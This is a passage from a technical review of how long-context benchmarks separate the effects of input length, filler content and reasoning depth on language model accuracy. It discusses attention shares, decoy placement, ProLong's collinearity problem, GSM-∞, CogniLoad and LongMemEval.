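This model lost 23.1 points when the filler was spaces and 1.6 points when it was neutral text. Spaces caused no such loss at 2,048 tokens. Du and colleagues chose spaces because they carry little information, but a page of spaces is unusual input for a model. Part of the loss that Du and colleagues measured with spaces could therefore come from the spaces themselves.

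The essays were visible, ordinary and unrelated to the exam questions, yet Llama-3.1-8B lost 24.2 points on MMLU with 30,000 tokens of them. Liu's experiments do not explain this loss. Most of it, 21.4 points, was already present at 7,500 tokens. In the MMLU prompts, the filler stood between the question and its four options, and this interruption may have mattered more than the filler's length. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama also lost 12.1 points with 7,500 spaces placed before the entire problem and 19.4 with 30,000.

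When Zhang and colleagues added 64,000 tokens of visible neutral prose to GSM8K problems, Qwen 2.5 7B scored only 2 points lower than without filler if the problem came last, but 34 points lower if it was in the middle. Even for a single model and a single kind of filler, the effect of the same added length can depend heavily on where the problem is placed.

### How tokens compete for attention

Both findings make more sense in the light of attention, the mechanism by which a model looks back over its context. Before producing a token, the model gives every earlier token a score for how well it matches what the model needs at that point. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and each token influences the next step in proportion to its share. If the evidence is a single token with score s, and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the share of the evidence is

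a = e^s / (e^s + e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

where e is about 2.718. Because the scores are exponents, a small difference in score makes a large difference in weight. A token with score 0 has a weight of 1, and a token with score 10 has a weight of about 22,026. Suppose that the evidence scores 10, each filler token scores 0, and a rival, a piece of competing text, scores 9.5.

| Other tokens in the context | Their total weight | Share of the evidence |
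|---|---|---|
| 1,000 filler tokens | 1,000 | 96% |
| 30,000 filler tokens | 30,000 | 42% |
| 1,000 filler tokens and one rival | 14,360 | 61% |

The rival weighs as much as 13,360 filler tokens, so competition takes a lot of attention from the evidence. But 30,000 harmless tokens together still take more than half of the attention, so length also matters. How much it matters depends on how low the filler scores. If each filler token scored −5 instead of 0, 30,000 of them would weigh only about 200, and the evidence would keep 99% of the attention.

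A real model repeats this calculation in many units called attention heads, most of which are not used to find evidence. Liu selected the eight heads in each model that attended most to the evidence and recorded the average share of their attention that went to it in 126,473 trials. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, this share accounted for 35–58% of the variation in how much the models lost, while length accounted for 2–8%. The comparison somewhat favours attention, because the lengths varied only fourfold. The result is a correlation, because Liu did not test whether changing the attention changed the answers.

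In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 35% and then rose steeply. With the scores in the example, the share would reach 35% at about 41,000 filler tokens. A padding test that stopped at 32,000 would misleadingly suggest that length has no effect, because it would miss the steep decline visible in a test that continued to 100,000.

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B. They hid a passage containing the answer to a question among filler passages of about the same length. The easy filler repeated one simple sentence, and the hard filler was Wikipedia passages that a search program had picked as relevant but that did not contain the answer. Hard passages scored on average 5.83 higher than easy ones, which gives each of their tokens about 340 times the attention weight. When a tenth of the filler is hard,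 that tenth therefore receives about 97% of the filler's total attention weight.

This explains why the first few hard passages lowered accuracy the most. In one set of questions at 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy when all the filler changed from easy to hard, and 58% of that loss had already occurred when only the first tenth had changed.

The formula does not explain the harm from masking. Masked tokens drop out of the sum, so the evidence should get a larger share of attention and the model should do better. The harm suggests that the gap in positions changes the score of the evidence itself or disturbs later steps.

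### Same length, different arrangement

The content of filler includes the order of its words as well as the words themselves. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, 128,000 tokens in all. The task was to find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. In a harder version, they added eight decoys, each made of five strings in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair, as in *bravo, delta, charlie, echo, foxtrot*. They either scattered the decoys through the list or clustered them around the correct sequence.

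| Model, high reasoning effort | No decoys | Decoys scattered | Decoys clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% | 64% |

The decoys, their number and the length were the same in the last two columns. Jain and Velingker suggest that a cluster forms a distinctive region, which the model can find and then examine closely. If so, the clustered decoys help the model find where to look. In lists of words taken from real documents, Opus 4.6 scored 61% without decoys and 93% with clustered ones, so text that the answer did not need raised the score by 32 points. Scattered decoys also lowered scores much less in those lists, where Opus 4.6 fell to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%.

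The models had 16,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and running out was the most common cause of failure. Scattered decoys may therefore cause failures by using up reasoning tokens, since the model has to check each one pair by pair. Without decoys, GPT-5.4 scored 62% with the 16,000-token limit and 92% with a limit of 128,000 tokens.

With that higher limit, Jain and Velingker also shortened the strings so that 60,000 fit into the same 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. A graph of accuracy against token count would place both tests at the same length, although one gave the model more than twice as many items to search.

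Chroma's widely known report *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and found that scores fell as the input grew, even on simple tasks. In the main test, models answered a question about a sentence hidden in essays or research papers. The sentence and the question stayed the same while the surrounding text grew, and the report concluded that this isolated the effect of length.

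Their other experiments cast doubt on that conclusion. When they shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, all 18 models did better than with the original order. The shuffled filler had the same sentences and length, so part of the loss in the original test came from the filler's coherence. Models also found a sentence about research more easily than one about writing when the filler was essays, but there was little difference when it was research papers. Adding sentences that nearly answered the question lowered scores too, and lowered them more in longer inputs.

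Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that models fail on long inputs, because it sells retrieval software, which lets customers send a model a few relevant passages instead of a long text. But it published the code for its experiments, and its results on competing text agree with those of researchers who have no such interest.

A seemingly minor change to the filler can also have a large effect. In one version of their test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the worked solutions in the surrounding arithmetic problems with more questions, so the filler looked like problems the model was supposed to solve. At 64,000 tokens, with the target problem in the middle, this lowered accuracy from 96% to 82% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 96% to 64% for Kimi-K2.6 and from 98% to 50% for GLM-5.1.

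The wrong answers support this explanation. For the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the correct answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when the target problem came last. In many of these cases, the models had apparently answered the wrong problem.

### What "the effect of length" can mean

Every added token is also content, so a tester cannot change length alone. The accuracy A(L, d) in the length-by-depth table also depends on the kind of filler, c, and should be written A(L, d, c). An effect of length is then a difference in accuracy between two lengths with c held constant, but there is more than one way to hold c constant.

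Gao and colleagues shortened contexts from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 while keeping the share of hard passages at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose by similar amounts at all three shares, which they attributed to the shorter context. But at a 20% share, the total amount of hard text also fell, from about 26,000 tokens to 5,000. The attention formula depends on the total weight of these competing passages, which had fallen by four fifths.

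Another of their tests is more convincing. It kept all 26,000 tokens of hard passages and removed only randomly chosen Wikipedia passages. Until the context was down to 47,000 tokens, this raised accuracy about as much as removing only hard passages from a context that started with far more of them. More ordinary text therefore seems to lower the accuracy of the two models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, even when the amount of competing text stays the same.

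In theory, some harm might come from length itself. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) analyses how the rotation that marks positions can fail in long contexts. In one kind of failure, moving a token by one place changes its attention score so little that the model can hardly distinguish neighbouring positions. This would hurt tasks that require finding the item just before or after another one, whatever the filler contained. The analysis covers a single attention head in a single layer, so it does not predict how much accuracy a whole model would lose.

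If filler never helps, the loss with the mildest visible filler is also an upper limit on the loss due to length alone. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, that limit is a few points for retrieving a code at 32,000 tokens and 1.6 points for MMLU at 4,096. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU at 30,000 tokens, the lowest available limit is 19.4 points, because nobody has tried a milder filler than spaces and essays. These limits are only approximate, since filler sometimes does help, as the clustered decoys did.

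For newer models, the limit is often low. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) reversed the padding design by removing filler from BABILong, a test that hides facts in long texts. This raised accuracy by 8.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10.4 for Sonnet 4.6, but by only 0.8 for Opus 4.7 and 1.7 for GPT-5.5, which were already close to their best possible scores. But BABILong, like FLenQA, is now too easy to reveal much about such models.

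*GraphNIAH* (2026), a harder test of reasoning over real-world graphs, leaves more room for scores to differ. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% at 200,000 tokens and 60% at 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. In a comparison of five kinds of filler, Gemini scored 88% with essays and 72% with computer code. Gemini's drop at the longer length was not statistically significant, nor was the gap between essays and code after a correction for making ten comparisons. Length and filler may still affect scores, because a test that cannot distinguish a 16-point difference from chance could easily miss a real effect.

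Someone who wants to know how a model will perform on longer inputs should therefore pad the test prompts with the kind of text those inputs will contain. For a law firm, adding earlier drafts of the same contract will probably lower accuracy much more than adding the same number of tokens from unrelated cases.

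## Varying the reasoning while the length stays fixed

Each kind of filler affects the score differently, so a tester may prefer to keep the text fixed and change the question. In a shared-context design, the model reads the same text several times, each time with a question that requires a different depth of reasoning, such as the two about the boathouse key in the novel. Because the text's length and wording don't change, neither can by itself explain a lower score on the deeper question. The scores fill one column of the length-by-depth table.

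Few novels contain long chains of dependent facts, so researchers mostly generate the text for such tests.

### A logic program and its proof

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, introduced ProLong, a test made of programs in Prolog, a programming language built on logic. A Prolog program is a list of rules and facts. Their example, with its lines in a different order, reads:

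```
p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).
t(X) :- u(X).
q(X,Y) :- r(X), t(Y).
u(X) :- v(X).
v(o1).
s(o1).
r(o2).
r(o1).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". Capital letters stand for any object, while o1 and o2 are particular objects. The first line therefore means that p holds for X and Y if q holds for Y and X, in that swapped order, and s holds for X. The last four lines are facts. The model has to decide whether a query, here p(o1,o2), follows from the program, and it can do so by working backwards:

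1. p(o1,o2) needs q(o2,o1) and s(o1), and s(o1) is a fact.
2. q(o2,o1) needs r(o2) and t(o1), and r(o2) is a fact.
3. t(o1) needs u(o1).
4. u(o1) needs v(o1), which is a fact, so the proof is complete.

The proof applies four rules, each depending on the one before, so the query has depth four. The letters mean nothing outside the program, so a model cannot answer from memory. With other names, the same program becomes an office policy under which Alice may use the personnel system if she has had security training and the company has approved her for that system.

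For each program, the generator also creates a query that does not follow from it. It copies the facts for a different pair of objects and changes one of them. For p(o3,o4), it might add s(o3), r(o4) and v(o5). The proof needs v(o3), so it fails at the last step. The generator puts both sets of facts into the same program and shuffles all the lines. Half of the queries are provable, so guessing scores 50%.

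### When length and depth grow together

The original test has 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, with two queries for each program. A query of depth 0 only requires checking whether the program contains a given fact. Deeper proofs branch because most rules have two or more conditions, and many of those conditions need other rules to prove them, so the programs grow much faster than the depth. The table gives medians.

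| Depth | Rules | Facts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 133 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 197 |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight models released between February and April 2026. All of them did very well at shallow depths, but most scored close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about as well as GPT-5.5 until depth 12, then dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 still scored 67% at depth 20. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest programs in about half a second.

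As the programs grew, many models answered more often that the query did not follow. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries, usually claiming that something in the program was missing. It correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable ones, but only 11% of its explanations for those identified the missing fact. A deep proof requires hundreds of lookups, so part of the apparent effect of depth may come from failed lookups.

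At depth 22, a low score could come from the 22 steps or from the 62,000 tokens. To separate the two, Al-Negheimish and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one quantity while the others stay the same. Theirs has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + m + β_L × length + β_d × depth

where p is the probability of a correct answer, b is a constant and m adjusts for the general ability of each model. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of a correct answer. Length enters as a logarithm, and both length and depth are measured in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how widely the values in the sample are spread. If β_L is −1, an increase of one standard deviation in length multiplies the odds by e^−1, or about 0.37.

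For four open models, the coefficient was −1.48 for length and −0.15 for depth, though the depth coefficient was not statistically significant. An increase of one standard deviation would reduce the odds by 77% for length and 14% for depth. Taken at face value, these figures mean that models have trouble with long programs but hardly any trouble with long proofs.

The correlation between length and depth was 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. When two quantities rise together this closely, a regression has little to go on in dividing the effect between them. The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much precision this costs. *No Multicollinearity*, a teaching text from the University of Wisconsin, gives the formula VIF = 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that the others account for. With only two quantities, R² is the square of their correlation:

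VIF = 1 / (1 − 0.97²) = 1 / 0.059 ≈ 17

The variance of each coefficient is therefore about 17 times what it would be if length and depth were uncorrelated, so its standard error is about four times as large. The 9,600 answers in this regression give about as precise an estimate of the separate effects of length and depth as 570 answers from a test that varied the two independently.

Many researchers treat a VIF of 10 as a sign of serious collinearity, but O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, warned against relying on such thresholds, and a large sample can partly offset a high VIF. Here the reported p-value for depth, 0.108, implies a standard error of about 0.09, so the depth coefficient plausibly lies between −0.33 and 0.03. Even −0.33 is far from the −1.48 for length. Al-Negheimish and colleagues attribute the lopsided split to noise,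 but noise of this size isn't enough to explain it.

A bigger problem is probably that the coefficient for length includes the effect of checking a larger proof. Depth accounts for 94% of the variation in length, so the regression can estimate the effect of length only from the remaining 6%. Much of that 6% comes from differences between programs of the same depth, where a longer program has more rules and its proof has more branches to check. More data of the same kind would make the coefficient more precise but wouldn't remove the effect of the larger proof.

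### One program, six depths

As a remedy, Al-Negheimish and colleagues made a shared-context version of the test. They generated 50 new programs of depth 10 and asked one provable and one unprovable query about each program at depths 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The shallower queries come from inside the longer proof. In the example program, p(o1,o2) has depth 4, q(o2,o1) depth 3, t(o1) depth 2 and u(o1) depth 1.

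Length and depth were now practically uncorrelated (0.0003). The same four open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three smaller Qwen models, answered the 600 questions. The coefficients were −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, both statistically significant. Depth, which had seemed negligible in the original test, now had a coefficient two thirds as large as length's.

The table compares the average accuracy of the four models in both versions. The last column gives the difference in points, calculated before rounding.

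| Depth | Original length | Original accuracy | Accuracy at 2,604 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 tokens | 99.1% | 85.5% | 13.6 |
| 2 | 197 tokens | 99.1% | 83.3% | 15.9 |
| 4 | 351 tokens | 97.8% | 77.3% | 20.5 |
| 6 | 690 tokens | 89.5% | 76.5% | 13.0 |
| 8 | 1,329 tokens | 84.3% | 74.7% | 9.5 |
| 10 | 2,543 tokens | 69.8% | 68.3% | 1.5 |

The two scores in the bottom row serve as a check. Both come from depth-10 queries about different programs of nearly the same length, and they differ by only 1.5 points.

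The other rows effectively test padding. The padding consists of rules and facts in the same format as the evidence, so it is far from neutral. It lowered scores by 13.6 points at depth 0 and 20.5 at depth 4, although the depth 4 programs received slightly less of it. This is consistent with added text harming deeper questions more, but the evidence is weak because the 400 answers per depth cover only 50 programs. Below the depth 4 row, the differences shrink because the original programs are already closer to 2,604 tokens.

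The score of 85.5% at depth 0 is surprisingly low, because these queries require only retrieval. The models have to check whether one particular fact appears in a text of four or five pages, and their context windows hold at least 256,000 tokens. If some of the correct answers were guesses, the models really solved about 71% of these queries and missed 29%. If they had missed each fact independently at that rate, they would have completed almost none of the depth-10 proofs, which need more than a hundred facts, but they solved about 37% of them. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain programs, models or runs. Some answers may have been cut off at the output limit, as happened to the two Qwen3.5 models with depth-10 programs in the original test.

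### The impossible cell

Accuracy fell by 30.9 points between the easiest and hardest conditions, from 99.1% at depth 0 and 133 tokens to 68.3% at depth 10 and 2,604 tokens. One way to divide this loss is to lengthen the text first and then deepen the question. Lengthening the text at depth 0 lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, to 85.5%. Deepening the question at 2,604 tokens lowered it by another 17.3 points.

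A tester cannot deepen the question first and then lengthen the text. That order would require an accuracy for depth 10 at 133 tokens, a cell of the length-by-depth table that no problem can fit. A depth-10 proof of this kind needs about 95 rules, while the 133-token prompt at depth 0 contains only two facts and the instructions.

The missing cell matters whenever reasoning and length interact, because the two orders then give different results. This happens in the earlier example of errors that compound over more steps, where accuracy falls from 99% on one step in the short text to 66% on eight steps in the long one.

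| Order | Loss attributed to length | Loss attributed to depth |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen first, then deepen | 4 points (99% to 95%) | 29 points (95% to 66%) |
| Deepen first, then lengthen | 26 points (92% to 66%) | 7 points (99% to 92%) |

Both rows describe the same model correctly. A tester with all four cells could report both orders or average them, but ProLong allows only one. If the missing accuracy lies anywhere between 68.3% and 99.1%, length could account for anything from none to all of the loss in the other order. The figures of 13.6 and 17.3 points are therefore correct for the order used, but they do not show that depth matters more than length.

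A chain of ten rules with one condition each, like the rules for t and u in the example, would come closer to filling the gap, because it reaches depth 10 with perhaps a hundred tokens more than the two-fact program. But it has ten rules to check instead of 95, so its score could not replace the missing one. To keep the scores comparable, testers would have to use such chains in every cell, and their results would then apply only to problems of that kind.

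### What else changes with the depth

In the shared-context version, every query uses the same program, but deeper queries need more of it. A depth-0 query needs a single fact, so almost the entire program is filler. Judging by the sizes of the original programs, a depth-2 query needs about 3 of the 95 rules, a depth-6 query about 23, a depth-8 query about 51 and a depth-10 query all of them. Evidence scope, the share of the context that is evidence, therefore increases with depth. Qin and colleagues face the same problem in their regression on natural texts, and they treat evidence scope as a source of difficulty separate from length and depth.

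The change could bias the result in either direction. A deeper query's proof is larger as well as longer, which inflates the measured effect of depth. Competing text also disappears as more of the rules become evidence. If that text lowers scores on shallow queries, its disappearance raises scores on deeper ones and hides part of the effect of depth. The 17.3 points are the net effect after these influences partly cancel.

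Some filler remains even at depth 10. Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe every rule and fact as necessary to the proof, but each program also contains the facts for the unprovable query, so roughly half of the facts are filler for any one query.

The coefficients of −0.54 and −0.36 are also hard to compare with each other, or with those from the original test, because a standard deviation is a different amount in each case. For depth, it is 6.9 steps in the original test, which runs from 0 to 22, and 3.4 steps in the shared-context version, which stops at 10. Dividing each coefficient by its standard deviation gives the effect of a single step:

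- −0.15 / 6.9 ≈ −0.02 in the original test;
- −0.36 / 3.4 ≈ −0.11 in the shared-context version.

The coefficient slightly more than doubled, but the estimated effect of one step became about five times as large. In the shared-context version, ten steps multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 0.35. This agrees well with the accuracies in the table, which give odds of 5.9 at depth 0 and 2.1 at depth 10.

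The comparison between length and depth is even more arbitrary. If Al-Negheimish and colleagues had asked only about depths 0, 2 and 4, the standard deviation would have been 1.6 steps. With the same effect per step, the coefficient for depth would have been about −0.17, and length would have looked three times as important. The coefficient for length also depends on the range sampled. In the original test, one standard deviation is roughly an eightfold increase in tokens, whereas the 50 depth-10 programs vary much less in length. The paper's claim of "comparable impact" is true for the ranges of length and depth it sampled.

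The evidence for the length coefficient is also weaker than 2,400 answers would suggest. Each program has the same length at every depth, so the coefficient depends entirely on differences between 50 programs, each of which accounts for 48 answers. The regression adjusts for differences between models but not between programs, so it treats those 48 answers as independent. A long program that happened to be unusually hard would therefore count 48 times.

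### Two steps with almost the same evidence

Evidence scope need not grow so quickly with depth. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 nodes and asked about the nodes exactly one, two or three steps from a starting node. Naming a node one step away requires one connection from the list, while naming a node two steps away requires two connections and a check that no direct connection exists. The two-step question therefore uses the same text and needs only slightly more evidence.

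The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning tokens. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three large open models, named a neighbour correctly 99–100% of the time, but a node two steps away only 9–40% of the time. In a network of this kind, about eight nodes are two steps from the start on average, so picking a node at random would succeed about 14% of the time. Neither length nor a large increase in evidence can explain the drop in accuracy from one step to two.

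The number of steps doesn't fully explain the failures either. The same three models usually fail the two-step question about the network, but they made no errors on two-step questions such as the birth year of a film's director. The prompt for those questions stated both facts under invented names, among 16 decoy chains with the same relations. Each film in this test has one director and each director has one birth year, so each step has only one possible continuation. A node in the network, however, has about three neighbours, and some two-step paths lead back to the starting node or to one of its direct neighbours.

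Detkov and colleagues extended the film questions to six steps, and Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three steps to 29% at six. This part of the study is no longer a shared-context test, because prompt length again rises with reasoning depth. Every decoy chain has as many facts as the real one, so the prompt grows from 17 facts for a one-step question to 102 for a six-step question.

### Problems made to order

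In a shared-context test, the tester can ask only the questions that a given text supports. A problem generator can instead produce a new text for each combination of length and difficulty. Zhou and colleagues wrote one for GSM-∞, their school arithmetic benchmark.

Each problem begins as a graph in which every node is a quantity and an arrow leads from each quantity to those calculated from it. The generator then turns the graph into sentences. A simplified version of one of its problems reads:

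- Bundle Ranch has 3 adult eagles.
- Bundle Ranch has twice as many adult owls as adult eagles.
- Hamilton Farm has four times as many adult owls as Bundle Ranch.
- How many adult animals does Bundle Ranch have?

The answer is 3 + 6 = 9. The model has to infer the addition from the word "animals", because it isn't stated in the text. Difficulty is the number of operations in the shortest solution. This count includes operations that do not depend on one another, so it measures the amount of work more than the reasoning depth.

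The sentence about Hamilton Farm is filler, which the generator adds as extra nodes in the graph. Arrows lead from the quantities needed for the answer to the added ones but never back, so the filler cannot change the answer. The filler uses the same animals, places and phrases as the evidence, which makes it competing text.

Zhou and colleagues checked this with a retriever, a search program that ranks pieces of text by how similar their meaning is to the question. On RULER's variable-tracking task, the retriever ranked the necessary pieces near the top, which explains why Llama 3.1 70B did so well with a quarter of the text. On GSM-∞ problems of the same length, the retriever ranked the necessary pieces and the filler similarly. Llama did far better on these problems with the full 8,000 tokens than with the retriever's selection, even when Llama could search repeatedly.

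A further comparison replaced the GSM-∞ filler with either a rambling commentary written by GPT-4o or stock sentences about the blue sky. With either replacement, Llama did better with the retriever than with the full text, so the retriever had failed on GSM-∞ because of the filler's content, not its amount. This makes GSM-∞ a better test of whether a model can work through a long text than a benchmark whose filler a retriever can remove. Its scores at different lengths also show the effect of more competing text rather than of length alone.

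In these now dated results, accuracy without filler fell along an S-shaped curve as the number of operations rose, staying near 100% at first, then dropping steeply and levelling off near zero. On problems of the medium type, such a curve accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the scores of the three models shown. The curve had the same shape for better models, but the drop came at a higher number of operations. On the hardest type, Llama 3.1 8B first fell below 50% accuracy at 6 operations, GPT-4o at 18, and DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, at 100.

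Zhou and colleagues compared lengths using the area under the curve. A model with perfect accuracy at ten successive operation counts and zero accuracy beyond them would have an area of 1,000. The table gives the average area across the three problem types for five of the ten models they tested with filler.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Loss from 8,000 to 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
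| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,182 | 896 | 813 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 935 | 477 | 314 | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 927 | 682 | 564 | 39% |
| Mistral Large | 914 | 564 | 319 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 479 | 395 | 356 | 26% |

DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Large were almost equal at 8,000 tokens, but at 32,000 Qwen scored much higher than the other two. Without filler, DeepSeek-V3 had scored well above both Qwen and Gemini. A reasoning test with short problems would have ranked these models in the wrong order for long ones.

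Newer models perform far better than these curves show. *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 87.1% of 500 selected GSM-∞ problems, compared with 47.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 12.2% for Qwen3-32B. However, the paper gives a single score for each model, which combines results across the operation counts and lengths that the generator was designed to vary separately.

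Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Because GSM-∞ uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the only way to make a problem much more complex is to add quantities, and each needs its own sentence. Therefore, as in ProLong, no problem can combine many operations with a very short text. The generator also checks that the numbers in the necessary part are positive and of ordinary size, but it doesn't check those in the filler. Odd values there sometimes confused the models and may explain some of the drop in performance at greater lengths.

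Problems with the same operation count can still differ in difficulty. The generator can hide one of the starting numbers and give a later result instead, so the model has to work backwards. On medium problems, 17 of the 18 models did worse with this reversed form. GPT-4o's area under the curve was 3,074 for forward problems and 1,953 for reversed ones, over the same range of operation counts and without filler.

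### Setting length, difficulty and relevance separately

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) objects that GSM-∞ does not let a tester adjust difficulty and filler independently of length. Its benchmark has a separate setting for each. A puzzle starts with a few people and their attributes, such as the colour of their socks and the music they last heard. Numbered statements then change these attributes, for example by making everyone who wears green socks listen to electronic music. At the end, the model must give one attribute of one person, such as the colour of Brent's socks.

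The tester chooses the number of statements (20 to 250), the share of them that change something about Brent (5% to 95%), and the difficulty level (1 to 10). The difficulty level determines the number of people and attributes and how many conditions a statement can have. Because the tester can combine these three settings in any way, the benchmark can vary evidence scope separately from depth, unlike ProLong.

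Unexpectedly, most of the 22 models did worst when between a quarter and a half of the statements were relevant, and better when the share was lower or higher. GPT-5 scored 97% at the lowest share, 89% in the middle and 91% at the highest. Puzzles in the middle range require a model to both follow changes and ignore irrelevant statements, while those at either extreme require mostly one or the other. An adjustment that assumes scores rise or fall steadily with evidence scope would therefore be wrong for these models.

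Kaiser and colleagues conclude that the number of statements is the main constraint on performance. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 100% with 20 statements to 76% with 250. But part of the loss in other models came from a 32,000-token limit on the puzzle and answer combined. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded this limit in 268 of the 350 puzzles with 250 statements, compared with 32 for GPT-5.

A larger problem is that the number of relevant statements grows with the total. When half the statements are relevant, a puzzle with 20 statements has 10 that change Brent's attributes, and one with 250 has 125. The decline could therefore come from the longer text, the longer chain of changes, or both. A fairer comparison is between 50 statements with 25% relevant and 250 statements with 5% relevant, because both puzzles contain about 12 changes to Brent and the second is five times as long.

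Even this comparison doesn't isolate length, because the model can't skip the irrelevant statements. Whether the rule about green socks applies to Brent depends on the colour of his socks at that point, so the model has to check every statement against his current attributes. Each added statement requires at least one more step, so the number of steps in CogniLoad partly depends on length.

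## Giving the model only the evidence, or no text at all

A tester can also remove text. In the evidence-only setting, often called the oracle setting, the model receives only the question and the evidence. In the no-context setting, it receives only the question. This method works for both natural and generated documents if someone has marked the evidence.

### Three scores for the same questions

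Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers the same 100 questions about long reports under three conditions.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Full text | 55% |
| Evidence only | 80% |
| No text | 30% |

Adding the rest of the reports to the evidence lowers the score by 25 points. With the full text, the model has to find the evidence, ignore competing text, connect scattered passages and reason after a long input. The gap doesn't show how much each of these contributes, so a tester should not report it as the loss from failed retrieval.

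The model scores 50 points higher with only the evidence than with no text. This gap shows how much the evidence helps, but not how well the model reasons, because questions that only require copying a date could produce the same gap. The full reports raise the score by 25 points over no text, half the gain from the evidence alone.

The 20 points the model still loses when given only the evidence may come from reasoning errors, but also from incomplete evidence, a wrong answer key or answers in the wrong format.

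Questions the model can answer without the text hide part of the drop in accuracy between evidence alone and the full text. Suppose a model scores 80% on 100 questions when given only the evidence and 55% when given the full text, a drop of 25 points. If it already knows 30 of the answers and gives them in both conditions, only the other 70 questions test its reading. On those, it gets 50 right from the evidence (71%) and 25 from the full text (36%), a drop of about 36 points. But if each question has four options, guessing alone would score about 25%, so a model that gets 30 right without the text may know hardly any of the answers.

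The averages also hide changes in both directions. If the model gets 25 fewer questions right with the full text, it could be that 25 right answers became wrong. It could also be that 45 right answers became wrong and 20 wrong ones became right, for instance because the marked evidence left out something useful. Only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish these cases.

### Chat histories and rewritten problems

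*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models use long chat histories. Each of its 500 questions depends on earlier conversations between a simulated user and an assistant. The user often reveals facts indirectly, for example by mentioning a new car while asking about car insurance. The evidence for a question can span up to six conversations, which the researchers placed among unrelated chats. The full history has about 50 conversations and 115,000 tokens.

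In the evidence-only setting, the model received only the conversations that contained evidence, but it received them whole, so some filler remained. Wu and colleagues also tried prompting the model to take notes on each conversation before answering.

| Model and prompt | Evidence only | Full history | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 87.0% | 60.6% | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o, notes first | 92.4% | 64.0% | 28.4 |
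| Llama 3.1 70B, direct answer | 74.4% | 33.4% | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, notes first | 84.8% | 28.6% | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct answer | 71.0% | 45.4% | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, notes first | 71.0% | 42.0% | 29.0 |

The paper gives GPT-4o's loss with direct answers as 30.3%, which is a share of its evidence-only score and corresponds to 26.4 points.

Taking notes widened the gap for Llama 3.1 70B by 15 points on the same questions and histories. About two thirds of the increase came from a better evidence-only score, so a larger gap doesn't always mean that a model handles long texts worse. The format of the conversations and the use of notes together changed GPT-4o's evidence-only score by up to 10 points, so that score isn't a fixed upper limit either.

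With the full history, the 70B model did worse than the 8B model. Ling and colleagues found a similar result on LongReason, the benchmark of rewritten short problems. The 70B model's accuracy fell from 63.3% at 64,000 tokens to 48.3% at 128,000, while the 8B model's fell only from 49.9% to 46.5%. The 70B model's large gap on LongMemEval may therefore be a problem near the end of its 128,000-token window more than an effect that grows steadily with length.

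LongReason provides a second evidence-only comparison, because its rewritten passages contain only the evidence when the filler is left out. GPT-4o scored 12 points lower on the 128,000-token version than on the version without filler, or about 16 points lower after a correction for guessing. Even the corrected drop is smaller than its gap on LongMemEval at a similar length. The two tests differ in the kind of filler they use and in how explicitly they state the evidence.

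Wording affects accuracy even when there is no filler. Ling and colleagues examined 20 problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved in their original form but not from the rewritten passages. The rewriting had introduced errors or ambiguities in only three, so the model failed the other 17 despite having the same information. Mistral Small, by contrast, scored higher on the rewritten passages (64.9%) than on the original problems (50.3%).

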